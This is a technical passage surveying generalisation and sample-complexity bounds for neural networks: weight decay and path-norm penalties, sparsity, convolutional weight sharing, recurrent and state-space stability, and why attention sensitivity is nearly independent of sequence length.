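Changing λ from 1/n to 1/n² makes the penalty more than a hundred million times weaker and raises n by 60 per cent, which is less than the increase from doubling W. At λ = 1/n the penalty on a reference network of norm 10 is about 0.0000015. At λ = 0.001 it would be 0.1, which is the whole target. In a parameter-counting bound for a shallow network, then, the role of regularisation is to keep R finite, and any small enough λ will do.

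The calculation requires a bounded loss, but the squared loss is not bounded when the weights can have norm 8,100. The usual solution is to clip the network's output to the range of the answers.

### When the penalty has to be strong

Much of the statistical work on regularised networks aims instead to remove the parameter count W from the bound. The penalty then has to limit the complexity of the network class, as W did before, so λ can no longer be tiny.

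An early result of this kind is due to E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*. Their penalty is λ times the path norm. For each hidden neuron, this multiplies the size of the outgoing weight by the sum of the absolute incoming weights, and then adds up the products. With d inputs, the gap between training and expected loss is at most roughly the path norm times 4√(2 ln(2d)/n), so they require λ to be at least that large. For a target without noise, the expected squared error is then at most a constant times

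G²/m + λG + (G + √ln(n/δ))/√n

where m is the number of hidden neurons and G measures how large the weights must be to represent the target. The width m appears only in the approximation error, so extra neurons never worsen the bound. For colour images with 3,072 input numbers and n = 10,000, the smallest permitted λ is about 0.17, or 1,700 times 1/n.

They also compared ŵ with a good reference network instead of the zero network, which gives a better radius. In the notation above, the same comparison gives

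‖ŵ‖² ≤ ‖w̃‖² + (Eₙ(w̃) − Eₙ(ŵ))/λ

If some network with small weights fits the data nearly as well as any other, the solution's weights are not much larger.

In their experiments with 10,000 hidden neurons and two classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection, regularisation raised test accuracy from 84.5 to 86.9 per cent. The path norm divided by √n, which governs their bound on the gap, fell from 58 to 0.14. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell slightly, from 98.8 to 97.8 per cent. Regularisation improved the bound by a factor of several hundred while barely changing the predictions. They used a λ ten times smaller than the theorem requires. E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, extended the approach to residual networks, with a path norm that gives more weight to paths through more nonlinearities.

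*Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks* (Taheri, Xie and Lederer, 2020) bounds the error of deep networks trained on noisy answers. It writes every network as a scale κ times a network whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, and penalises only κ, with strength λ. The largest correlation between the noise and any network of unit size, called the effective noise, determines how much training can lower the squared loss by fitting noise. If λ is at least as large as the effective noise, the squared error at the training inputs is at most the minimum, over all networks, of the approximation error plus 2λκ. The bound has no separate estimation term because λ already accounts for estimation error.

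For L hidden layers, the required λ is of order (2/L)^L · √(L ln(2W)) · ln(2n)/√n, multiplied by the typical size of the inputs. One example in the paper has ten hidden layers of 50 neurons and W = 27,550 weights. A thousand times as many weights would raise √ln(2W) by only 28 per cent. The factor (2/L)^L shrinks as L grows, but κ offsets this. If the absolute weights in each layer add up to v, then κ is ((L + 1)v)^(L+1), and the product λκ grows roughly as (2v)^L.

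The theorem does not show how to find the right λ, because the effective noise depends on a noise distribution that the learner does not know. *Statistical guarantees for sparse deep learning* (2022) reports the same problem with its own tuning parameters and adds that cross-validation, the natural way to choose them, has no guarantee of finding the right values.

Bounds of this kind shrink as 1/√n. In *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024) proved that no learning method can do better in the worst case over networks with a limit on the sum of absolute weights. For a fixed depth and limit, the worst-case squared error is at least a constant times √(ln(d)/n). They conclude that 1/√n is the correct rate for deep learning without further assumptions. This conclusion is too broad, because for a fixed layout the fast rate of order W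 · ln(n)/n eventually falls below any multiple of 1/√n. Their lower bound can therefore describe only networks that are large relative to the sample.

### Sparsity penalties

A penalty can also reduce the parameter count instead of removing it. With at most s nonzero weights, s replaces W in the entropy bound, as noted earlier, but the cover must also allow for every choice of which weights they are. There are at most W^s choices, a step that *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) also uses, so

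metric entropy ≤ s · ln(1 + 2RΛ/ε) + s · ln W

With W = 1 million, s = 10,000 and RΛ/ε = 100,000, this is about 260,000, compared with 12.2 million for the full network. Slightly more than half of the 260,000 comes from choosing the positions.

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, built an oracle inequality on such a count. For networks with weights between −1 and 1 and at most s of them nonzero, the expected squared error is at most a constant times the approximation error, plus a term of order

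s · ln(n · (s + 1)^L · d) / n

The total number of weights does not appear in the bound, because a network with s nonzero weights has at most s active neurons per layer. The bound also has a term for incomplete optimisation, and Schmidt-Hieber proved a matching lower bound, so a method that fails to minimise the training loss has a higher expected loss.

The best value of s depends on the smoothness of the target function, which the learner does not know. Schmidt-Hieber conjectured that a penalty of λs would adapt automatically and left weight decay to future work. Ohn and Kim (2020), in *Nonconvex Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks and its Optimality*, showed that a similar penalty does adapt. Each weight adds λ times its absolute value divided by a threshold τ, up to a maximum of λ. With λ of order (ln n)⁵/n, the expected squared error is at most about twice the smallest sum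 of approximation error and penalty. The estimator then attains the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when the smoothness is unknown.

The proof needs a threshold τ so small that ln(1/τ) is at least a large constant times (ln n)². Even if that constant were 1, τ would have to be at most about 10⁻³⁷ for n = 10,000. At that scale the penalty is practically a count of nonzero weights, and its gradient provides almost no information about which weights to remove.

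Penalising the sum of absolute weights is easier to optimise than penalising the number of nonzero weights, and it often produces zeros. Taheri and colleagues' bound for this penalty scales with √(ln W) times a power of the norm and shrinks as 1/√n. A sparsity bound scales with s · ln W and shrinks as 1/n, so it is better when a few weights suffice and n is large.

### Rescaling and what weight decay controls

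One objection to using the norm at all is that rescaling a ReLU neuron by a factor c can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing the function. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out that two weight vectors can therefore be arbitrarily far apart while the networks' outputs barely differ, which makes any bound based on that distance arbitrarily pessimistic.

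The covering argument still holds because it needs only one weight vector in the ball for each function. The relevant norm is therefore the smallest among all weight vectors that give the same function. A penalised solution always has this norm, since otherwise rescaling its weights would lower the penalty without changing the training loss.

*PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for one hidden layer, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the products ‖u‖‖a‖, where u is a neuron's incoming weights and a its outgoing weights. Multiplying u by c and dividing a by c makes the neuron's contribution to the squared norm c²‖u‖² + ‖a‖²/c². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives 2‖u‖‖a‖. For example, a neuron with incoming norm 100 and outgoing norm 0.01 contributes 10,000 to the squared norm, but only 2 after balancing. Each product limits how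 steeply that neuron's output can vary with its input.

A sum of unsquared products can remove whole neurons, much as a penalty on absolute values removes single weights, whereas a sum of squares spreads weight evenly. Yang and colleagues report that gradient descent with weight decay rarely reaches these sparse solutions in practice. They propose an algorithm that penalises the products directly and reaches sparse solutions faster.

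Depth strengthens the effect. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, analyse sums of many small L-layer networks. If the layer norms of one subnetwork multiply to p, its smallest possible squared norm is L · p^(2/L). With four layers, this minimum is 16 for one subnetwork with p = 16, but totals 64 for sixteen subnetworks with p = 1. Weight decay thus concentrates the function in a few subnetworks. Their error bound does not depend on the number of subnetworks, provided there are enough, and the learner has to tune only λ. The bound includes a constant term that more data cannot remove, but this term shrinks exponentially with depth.

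The most recent work often limits the product of the layers' norms instead of the sum of their squares. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, because rescaling whole layers of a network without biases preserves the product but not the sum of squares. They proved that the approximation error falls as a power of the limit, at any width above a threshold. For functions composed of simple parts, the required n grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each part, not with the total number of inputs. Weight decay also controls the product, since a total squared norm of R² over L layers allows a product of at most (R/√L)^L.

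These results describe exact minimisers, which training may not find. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) notes that gradient descent in the limit of small steps generally follows different paths from two rescaled versions of the same starting network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that, for one family of networks, gradient descent with weight decay comes close to the set of networks with the lowest training loss. Large networks usually train with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The two procedures differ for optimisers that rescale the gradient of each weight, so the inequality that gave the radius 1/√λ need not hold.

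*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay pushes weight matrices towards low rank, so they act along fewer independent directions. Moderate decay could give better results than none, and networks with very strong decay still generalised at a much lower rank. These networks all have the same W in a parameter-counting bound, and their norms affect only the logarithm.

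## When input size drops out, and when it does not

The input length T does not appear explicitly in the entropy bound W · ln(1 + 2RΛ/ε), but W, R and Λ can all depend on it. Weight sharing makes W independent of T. Whether the bound still depends on T is then determined mostly by the sensitivity Λ, which varies with T very differently in convolutional and recurrent networks.

### Four places where input length can enter

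T can affect the number of examples needed through the parameter count, the parameter sensitivity, the scale of the inputs and the loss, and the size of network that the task requires. If every condition in the middle column of the table holds, the bound does not depend on T. If the weaker conditions in the right column hold, the bound grows only as a power of ln T.

| Where T enters | Bound free of T | Bound with only ln T |
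|---|---|---|
| Parameter count W | The same weights serve every position | W grows as a power of ln T |
| Sensitivity Λ | Λ stays below a fixed limit at every length | Λ grows as a power of T |
| Scale of inputs and loss | Both stay within fixed limits | Input norm grows as a power of T, loss range as a power of ln T |
| Network needed for the task | One size and weight radius suffice at every length | W grows as a power of ln T, the weight radius as a power of T |

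Λ can grow fast without increasing the bound much, because it is inside the logarithm. If Λ = T³, then ln Λ is about 21 for T = 1,000 and 41 for T = 1,000,000. But if Λ = 1.1^T, then ln Λ is about 0.095T, and the bound grows in proportion to T even though W is fixed.

The scale of the inputs usually has little effect on the bound. An input of T tokens, each of norm 1, has norm √T, which adds ½ ln T to the logarithm. Gaussian tokens need slightly more care, because their values have no upper limit and the covering argument requires one. The largest of T independent standard Gaussian values is typically close to √(2 ln T), or about 3.7 for T = 1,000 and 5.3 for T = 1,000,000. A proof can therefore truncate the inputs a little above that level with almost no loss.

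The range of the loss matters more, since it multiplies the whole margin. If the correct answer can be as large as the largest token, the range of the squared loss grows in proportion to ln T. Under the slow rate, n is proportional to the square of that range. Going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles ln T, which multiplies n by four, in addition to any change in the entropy.

The last row of the table concerns approximation error. A class of fixed size may have a sample complexity that does not depend on T and still contain no network that performs well on long inputs. For example, a recurrent network stores everything it has read in a single fixed-size state, so if a task can require recalling any earlier token, the size of that state must grow with T.

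### Images and weight sharing

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A fully connected first layer with 64 neurons needs 64 weights for each of those numbers, or 9.6 million in total. At 448 × 448 pixels it needs 38.5 million.

A convolutional layer instead applies small filters to every patch of the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so 64 filters have 1,728, whatever the image size. But a fully connected output layer with 1,000 classes placed directly after it would need 3.2 billion weights, one for each combination of position, filter and class. If the network first averages each filter's output over all positions, the output layer needs only 64,000.

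If a layer's filter weights change by a matrix of norm Δ, its output changes by at most kΔ‖x‖ for an input x and patches of k × k pixels, even though each weight acts at thousands of positions. The output at a patch x_p changes by at most Δ‖x_p‖, so the squared changes over all patches add up to at most Δ² times the sum of ‖x_p‖². Each pixel belongs to at most k² patches, so that sum is at most k²‖x‖², and taking the square root gives the bound.

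With 3 × 3 filters, the factor k is 3 for any image, so image size matters only through ‖x‖. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, ‖x‖ is at most 388 for the image above. Doubling the height and width doubles this bound and adds 0.69 to the entropy per weight. Averaging over positions removes this dependence too, because the average change is at most Δ times the largest patch norm.

The early results on convolutional networks, from 2018 and 2019, made this precise for deep networks. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how far the weights move from their initial values. Write βᵢ for the norm of the change in layer i, treated as one large matrix acting on the whole image, and β for the sum over all layers. If each layer starts with norm 1, it ends with norm at most 1 + βᵢ, and the product over L layers is at most (1 + β/L)^L,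 which is less than e^β. For images of norm at most 1 and a loss that changes by at most λ per unit change in the output, the sensitivity is then at most λe^β. Its logarithm is β + ln λ, and for β of at least 5 the difference between expected and training loss is at most a constant times

√( (W(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The number of pixels does not appear in the bound. If the images have norm at most χ, the bound gains a term ln χ alongside ln λ, so the input scale is inside the logarithm, as expected. The distance β is outside the logarithm. When each of L layers moves by a fixed amount, β is proportional to L, which gives the same depth factor as for fully connected networks.

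Long and Sedghi compared their bound with older results on a convolutional network in which every layer starts as the identity and each weight then increases by 1/k². A 2017 bound for fully connected networks grows in proportion to the number of pixels and exponentially with depth when applied to this network. Long and Sedghi's bound grows linearly with depth and does not depend on the number of pixels.

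Long and Sedghi also trained a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with varying numbers of channels. The gap between training and test error stayed almost flat as W increased, although the formula contains √W. As an explanation, they suggest that larger networks ended up closer to their initial weights. For the formula to stay flat, β would have to fall as fast as W rises.

A bound that counts each shared weight once can still depend on input size, depending on how the proof measures the layer. *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) limits the square root of the sum of squared filter weights, but its bound for a convolutional layer still contains the square root of the number of positions, which is 224 for a 224 × 224 output. Writing the layer as a full matrix produces the same factor, because each filter then appears once per position, which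 multiplies the sum of squares by the number of positions. The calculation above avoids this factor by using the most the layer can stretch a signal, which does not change when a filter is repeated over disjoint patches.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) lowers the count further by making a layer's contribution depend on its rank, the number of independent directions along which it acts. For a layer with U filters on patches of d numbers, the product U · d becomes (U + d) times the rank, regardless of the number of patches. With 512 filters on patches of 4,608 numbers, a rank of 50 lowers the count from 2.4 million to 256,000.

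### Do convolutional networks really need fewer examples?

All of these are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one architecture does not prove that it needs fewer examples than another. Proving that also requires a lower bound for the larger network.

*How Many Samples are Needed* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) made the first attempt. In its simplest model, a filter with m weights slides over an input of T numbers, and the network adds up the results. Each label is the output of such a network plus noise, and the learner picks the filter with the smallest squared error. With n examples, the root-mean-square error is at most of order √(m ln T / n), so about m · ln(T)/ε² examples are enough for an error of ε. A fully connected network needs at least a constant times T/ε². For a filter of 27 weights and T = 150,528, the second expression is about 470 times the first, ignoring constants.

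In this result, ε is the root mean squared error. Excess risk under the squared loss is the mean squared error, so reaching an excess risk of ε takes about m · ln(T)/ε examples, which is the fast rate. The weights can have any size, but the result assumes that some network in the class gives the true average answer and that the inputs vary by a comparable amount in every direction.

The network also has no nonlinear activation. It is a linear function whose T coefficients are all determined by m numbers, so the proof needs no limit on the weights. If the network learns a separate output weight for each position instead of adding up the results, the lower bound rises from order m to order m + T/s, where s is the number of inputs the filter shifts by at each step.

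*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) argues that this comparison is not a true separation, because Du and colleagues proved the upper and lower bounds for different classes of tasks. The lower bound holds because a fully connected network can represent any linear function of T inputs, and some of those functions are harder to learn than any convolutional one. The lower bound therefore does not show how many examples a fully connected network needs on a task that a convolutional network can solve.

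An unrestricted learning method could make a fully connected network imitate a convolutional one by setting most of its weights to zero and tying the rest together, so a lower bound that covers every learning method cannot show that fully connected networks need more samples than convolutional ones. Researchers therefore usually consider only methods that, like gradient descent from a random Gaussian start, work equally well when the same rotation is applied to every input. Such methods have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

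With this restriction, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues proved a separation on a single task in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024). An input has T patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1, plus noise, and the others contain only noise. The network has to predict the sign. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one and with a locally connected one, which looks at the same patches but has a separate filter for each position.

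The orders of magnitude below are for an image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into 196 patches of 768 numbers each. They leave out constants, logarithms and a common factor for the noise level.

| Network | Weights | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | d = 768 | at most T + d = 964 |
| Locally connected | T · d = 150,528 | at least T · d = 150,528 |
| Fully connected | T² · d = 29.5 million | at least T² · d = 29.5 million |

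The lower bounds equal the parameter counts, so W is the right measure of sample complexity for these methods. The convolutional network's upper bound includes an extra T that is not in its parameter count. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this T to their analysis of gradient descent and suggest that it may result from using an efficient algorithm.

Most of these analyses treat the positions as independent, but neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied how correlation affects the comparison. A small convolutional network generated the correct answers, and each training step used a new example. With uncorrelated positions, the locally connected network went through exactly the same stages of learning as the convolutional one but needed T times as many examples, matching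 its T times as many parameters.

Correlation between the positions can shrink this advantage. At equal learning rates and with noisy answers, the convolutional network's final error rises with the correlation while the locally connected network's does not change, and the locally connected network ends up with the lower error. If each network uses the best learning rate for its training time, the locally connected one is better early on and the convolutional one later. The theory is exact only when the number of values per position is very large and the number of positions is fixed, so it does not cover growing T.

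### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a state vector h and updates it at each step by

h_t = σ(U h_{t−1} + V x_t)

where U and V are the same at every step. The output is a linear function of the last state. Although W is the same at every length, the signal passes through U up to T times, so the network behaves like one with T layers.

To see the effect on Λ, write ρ for the norm of U and suppose that the inputs, V and the output weights all have norm at most 1. The activation function σ leaves 0 at 0 and never moves two numbers further apart. A change in V alters the state a little at every step, and each later step multiplies the alteration by at most ρ. The total effect on the output, per unit change in V, is at most

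1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)

Changing U has a larger effect, because the resulting change at each step is also proportional to the size of the state, which can grow in the same way. Summing these contributions gives the following values of ln Λ.

| Norm ρ | Changing V, T = 1,000 | Changing U, T = 1,000 | Changing U, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 98 | 104 | 965 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

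For ρ = 1.1 and T = 1,000, ρ^T alone contributes about 95 to the entropy per weight. The entropy per weight is then proportional to T, and so is n. At ρ = 1 the entropy grows with ln T, and below 1 it stops growing once T is well above 1/(1 − ρ). A 10 per cent difference in one norm can therefore change the bound from independent of T to proportional to T.

*On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and Zhao, 2019) bases its bound on a sensitivity estimate of this kind. For ρ below 1, the number of examples is of order W/ε², apart from logarithms. For ρ above 1, it is of order W^(3/2) · T/ε², whereas the best earlier bound grew exponentially with T. The improvement comes from the tanh activation, which keeps every entry of the state between −1 and 1. This limits the size of the output, and the remaining growth appears only inside a logarithm.

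At ρ = 1 they list a factor of T², which looks worse than the table above. This factor appears because their bound multiplies the entropy by the squared range of the output. Tanh limits that range, which caps the factor at √W. With a loss between 0 and 1, the simpler covering argument avoids the factor altogether, leaving W · ln T.

Keeping ρ below 1 limits the network's memory, since the influence of an input shrinks by at least a factor of ρ at each step. At ρ = 0.9, a token from 100 steps ago affects the state at most 0.003 per cent as much as the current one. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generalisation and what the network can represent. They suggest it may explain why constraints that keep ρ at 1 work well in practice. They also show that gates, which let networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) control how much of the state to keep, can introduce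 further shrinking factors.

Du and colleagues analysed a recurrent network with no activation function and no limit on its weights. With r hidden units and d numbers per token, where r is at most d, their upper bound on the number of examples n needed for a root-mean-square error of ε is of order (d + T) · r/ε², ignoring logarithms. When r is much smaller than d and T, (d + T) · r is far smaller than T · d, the number of coefficients in a fully connected network on the same input. For sequences much longer than d, however, the upper bound grows in proportion to T while their lower bound stays at r · d/ε², so their analysis does not settle whether this network needs more examples for long sequences.

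### Noise and finite precision

For networks with the sigmoid activation, an S-shaped function with bounded output, the dependence on T is real if the weights can be any real numbers. In 2023, Pour and Ashtiani, in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity*, proved that for every T of at least 3 and every W of at least 19 there is a recurrent architecture that needs at least a constant times

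(W · T + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. The loss in this theorem is the ramp loss, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls gradually as a classification becomes more confident. The result extends a lower bound on VC dimension from 1998, and it holds for every learning method.

One way to understand the factor T is to think of a weight as an infinite string of digits. A recurrent network can amplify ever finer digits as it runs, so more of them can affect the output when the sequence is longer. With ρ = 1.1, a thousand steps magnify a difference by about 2^137, so digits far beyond the precision of any ordinary number format could change the answer.

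Pour and Ashtiani showed that a little noise removes this ability. They added independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the output of every neuron and took the average output over the noise as the prediction. The number of examples is then at most of order

(W · ln(T/σ) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

apart from smaller logarithmic factors, and the weights can still have any size. With σ = 10⁻⁷, ln(T/σ) is 23 for a thousand steps and 30 for a million. The lower bound for the network without noise grows a thousandfold over the same range.

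The proof compares the probability distributions of two networks' states instead of the states themselves. Suppose one step of the two networks, starting from the same state, gives distributions that differ by at most τ in the probability of any event. Processing two distributions in the same way never increases this difference, so errors add up instead of being multiplied by ρ at each step, and after T steps the difference is at most Tτ. An accuracy of ε then requires τ to be about ε/T, which adds only ln T per weight to the logarithm of the covering number. Since every step uses the same function, the proof needs to cover that function only once.

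Pour and Ashtiani argue that the noisy result is more realistic. If σ is smaller than the computer's rounding error, adding the noise changes nothing in practice, yet the bound grows only logarithmically in 1/σ. The earlier bit count leads to the same conclusion more directly, since with 32 bits per weight the entropy is at most 22W for every T and every ρ. At ρ = 1.1, this is already smaller than the covering bound for sequences of 200 steps.

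Noise and rounding do not remove every disadvantage of a long input. If a task depends on very fine differences in the state, noisy or rounded networks may all solve it poorly, which raises the approximation error instead.

### State-space models and stability

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose state update is linear,

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t

where u_t is the input at step t. Deep versions put nonlinear functions between several such layers. Because the update is linear, the condition for forgetting is weaker than ρ < 1. It is enough that every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which makes the model stable. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a norm above 10, so it can amplify a signal at first, but both its eigenvalues are 0.5 and its powers shrink to zero.

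Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, proved a bound for stacks of stable layers that contains no T. Each layer contributes a factor that measures its total response to an input. If A has norm below β, with β < 1, this factor is at most about ‖B‖‖C‖/(1 − β), where C is the matrix that reads the output from the state. With B and C of norm 1, this limit is 10 for β = 0.9 and 1,000 for β = 0.999. These factors multiply the margin, and n grows with the square of their product, so the bound still requires many more samples for a model with a long memory.

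The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the norm of the whole input sequence. If each token has norm 1, a sequence of T tokens has norm √T, the margin grows by the same factor, and the required n is proportional to T. Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention*, object that deep learning applications generally do not satisfy this assumption. They limit the size of each token instead.

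*From Generalization Analysis to Optimization Designs for State Space Models* (2024) addresses the same problem with a bound based on the mean and variance of the data at each position. If both stay within fixed limits over time, the exponential decay of a stable model keeps the bound finite. According to Honarpisheh and colleagues, the bound grows as a power of ln T and applies only when the model stays close to a continuous-time version.

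Honarpisheh and colleagues studied selective state-space models, the kind used in the Mamba language models. In these models, the input determines the step size Δ_t at each step t, and the state is multiplied by the matrix exponential e^(Δ_t · A), where A is fixed. Over T steps, these factors combine into e^((Δ_1 + … + Δ_T) · A), so whether the state grows or decays depends on s, the largest real part of any eigenvalue of A. They proved a bound that does not depend on T when s < 0 and one that grows exponentially with T when s > 0. For simplified selective layers, *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025) derives a bound that depends only weakly on sequence length.

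They added a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. For s > 0, the complexity is at least proportional to ((1 + s)^T − 1)/s, which is about 10⁴² for s = 0.1 and T = 1,000. The complexity is large only because the network's outputs are, so the bound does not mean that learning takes exponentially many examples. The proof fixes the whole network except for one output weight. With a loss between 0 and 1, a class with a single free weight is easy to learn, and its parameter-counting bound is at most proportional to T.

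The length-free bound for s < 0 gets worse as the smallest step the model can take shrinks, because the state hardly decays during very small steps. Mamba computes its step sizes with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that can come extremely close to zero. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) puts the guaranteed minimum as low as 10⁻²¹. With s = −1, the factor in the length-free bound would be about 10⁴². This factor is the limit of a sum that reaches only about 500,000 after a thousand steps, so the version of the bound that depends on T is far better for any realistic length. Inside a logarithm, the thousand-step sum would add only about 13 per weight.

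Humphries and Midgley do not need a minimum step size for a related problem, bounding how far a small change in the input can move the state. The closest earlier bound they found uses absolute changes in the step size and grows linearly with T unless the steps have a lower limit. They use relative changes instead, which helps because of how an old input decays. If z is the total decay since that input, its remaining influence is e^(−z). A relative change of 1 per cent in every step changes z by 1 per cent and the influence by about 0.01 · z · e^(−z), which is never more than 0.4 per cent, however many steps there were.

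Their bound holds at every length, and for small changes it is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible. For step sizes between fixed limits, a bound based on the older analysis is tighter for at most the first eight steps. With Mamba's softplus, the bound based on the older analysis is looser at every length. The result concerns changes in the input, and a covering argument would need a similar result for changes in the weights.

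Experiments by Honarpisheh and colleagues suggest that training favours stability. They trained models with one selective layer on three tasks: finding the majority symbol in a sequence, classifying film reviews, and evaluating nested lists of operations. When they started from an unstable model with s = 0.1, the initial loss grew exponentially with T. Training succeeded only when it pushed s towards zero, and it failed on long sequences. When they started from s = 0, the gap between training and test loss showed no consistent trend with length. The models settled close to the boundary of stability, where the guarantee is weakest and the model's memory is longest.

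## Why attention can be nearly independent of sequence length

A recurrent network passes its state through the same matrix T times, so the parameter sensitivity Λ can compound at every step. Attention in a transformer combines all T tokens in one step by taking a weighted average. The weights sum to one, which limits the effect of a small parameter change however many tokens there are.

### What an attention head computes

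Let the tokens be vectors x₁, …, x_T of d numbers each. An attention head has three matrices Q, K and V, each with k rows and d columns, and a fourth matrix O with d rows and k columns. To compute the output at position i, the head multiplies x_i by Q to get a query. It multiplies every token x_j by K to get a key and by V to get a value. The score of token j is the inner product of the query and the key:

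a_j = (Qx_i) · (Kx_j)

The softmax function turns the T scores into positive weights that sum to one,

p_j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_T))

and the head's output is O(p₁Vx₁ + … + p_T Vx_T). In a causal transformer, the kind behind most language models, the sums run only over tokens up to position i. A layer adds the outputs of several heads to x_i, a step known as a residual connection, and then applies the same small feedforward network to each token separately.

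With d = 768 and k = 64, one head has 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 parameters, and twelve heads have 2.4 million. A feedforward network with 3,072 hidden neurons has another 4.7 million, not counting biases. None of these numbers depends on T. Each head computes T² scores, so longer inputs need more computing time, but the scores are not parameters. A fully connected layer that maps 1,000 such tokens to 1,000 new ones would need about 590 billion weights.

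### How far the softmax weights can move

Suppose a change in Q and K moves every score by at most τ. The numerator and denominator of each weight p_j then each change by a factor between e^(−τ) and e^τ, so p_j changes by a factor between e^(−2τ) and e^(2τ). For small τ, this is a relative change of at most about 2τ. Since the weights sum to one, this rough argument bounds the sum of their absolute changes by about 2τ.

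The exact version moves the scores from their old values to their new ones in a straight line over one unit of time. Let u_j be the total change in score j, and let ū = p₁u₁ + … + p_T u_T be the average change under the current weights. Differentiating the softmax formula shows that p_j changes at the rate p_j · (u_j − ū). Both u_j and ū lie between −τ and τ, so the bracket is at most 2τ in absolute value. Adding up over all tokens gives a total rate of at most 2τ · (p₁ + … + p_T) = 2τ, and therefore

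|p₁ − p₁′| + … + |p_T − p_T′| ≤ 2τ

If τ = 0.01, the attention weights change by at most 0.02 in total, whether the sequence has 10 tokens or a million. The sum has T terms, but each is multiplied by p_j and the p_j sum to 1, so a longer sequence spreads the same total over more tokens. If a million tokens have equal scores, and half of the scores rise by 0.01 while the other half fall by 0.01, each weight changes by about 1 per cent of a millionth and the total change is about 0.01. This is essentially the worst case, because the mean absolute deviation of numbers between −τ and τ is at most τ. The factor 2 in the bound is therefore unnecessary, although the published proofs keep it.

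Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, prove the inequality for any probability distribution over tokens, including a continuous one, so it also covers the limit of infinitely many tokens. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) derives it from the same derivative and notes that it does not depend on the size of the scores either. It is the same for scores of 1,000 as for scores of 1, though larger weights on the inputs make the scores change more.

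### From one head to L layers

To keep T out of the bound for a whole layer, measure a sequence by its largest token norm b. If one instead treats the sequence as a single long vector, its norm can be b√T, and the length returns. Write M for the product QᵀK, so that the score is x_i · Mx_j, and include O in V. For a second head with matrices M′ and V′, the outputs at any position differ by at most

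b · ‖V − V′‖ + 2b³ · ‖V′‖ · ‖M − M′‖

The first term is an average of T vectors, each of norm at most b‖V − V′‖. In the second term, each score changes by at most b²‖M − M′‖, so the softmax weights change by at most twice that in total. Each weight multiplies a value of norm at most b‖V′‖. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) uses the same two steps and measures sequences in the same way.

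In a deep network, the tokens that enter a layer may already differ because of changes in earlier layers. Suppose they differ by at most h, and that M and V have norm at most s. The scores then move by at most 2bsh, because the difference affects both the query and the key. With the residual connection, the outputs differ by at most

(1 + s + 4b²s²) · h

This factor multiplies across layers, which is how depth and weight size enter Λ. The token norm can also grow, from b to at most b(1 + s) in one layer at any T, because the norm of an average is at most the largest norm among its terms. The feedforward network stretches differences further, but it acts on each token separately, so it adds no dependence on T.

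The table gives ln Λ for a network with one head per layer, no feedforward networks, s = 1 and input tokens of norm 1. In the middle column, a projection after each layer keeps every token norm at 1 or below. In the right column, the norms may double at each layer.

| Layers | ln Λ, token norms kept at 1 | ln Λ, token norms free to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 29 |
| 12 | 21 | 108 |
| 24 | 42 | 416 |

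Every entry holds for any sequence length T. Doubling the depth doubles the middle column but quadruples the right one, because the larger tokens in later layers make the scores more sensitive. In the right column, the number of nats per weight soon exceeds the 22 that 32-bit storage allows, and counting bits then gives a better bound than covering.

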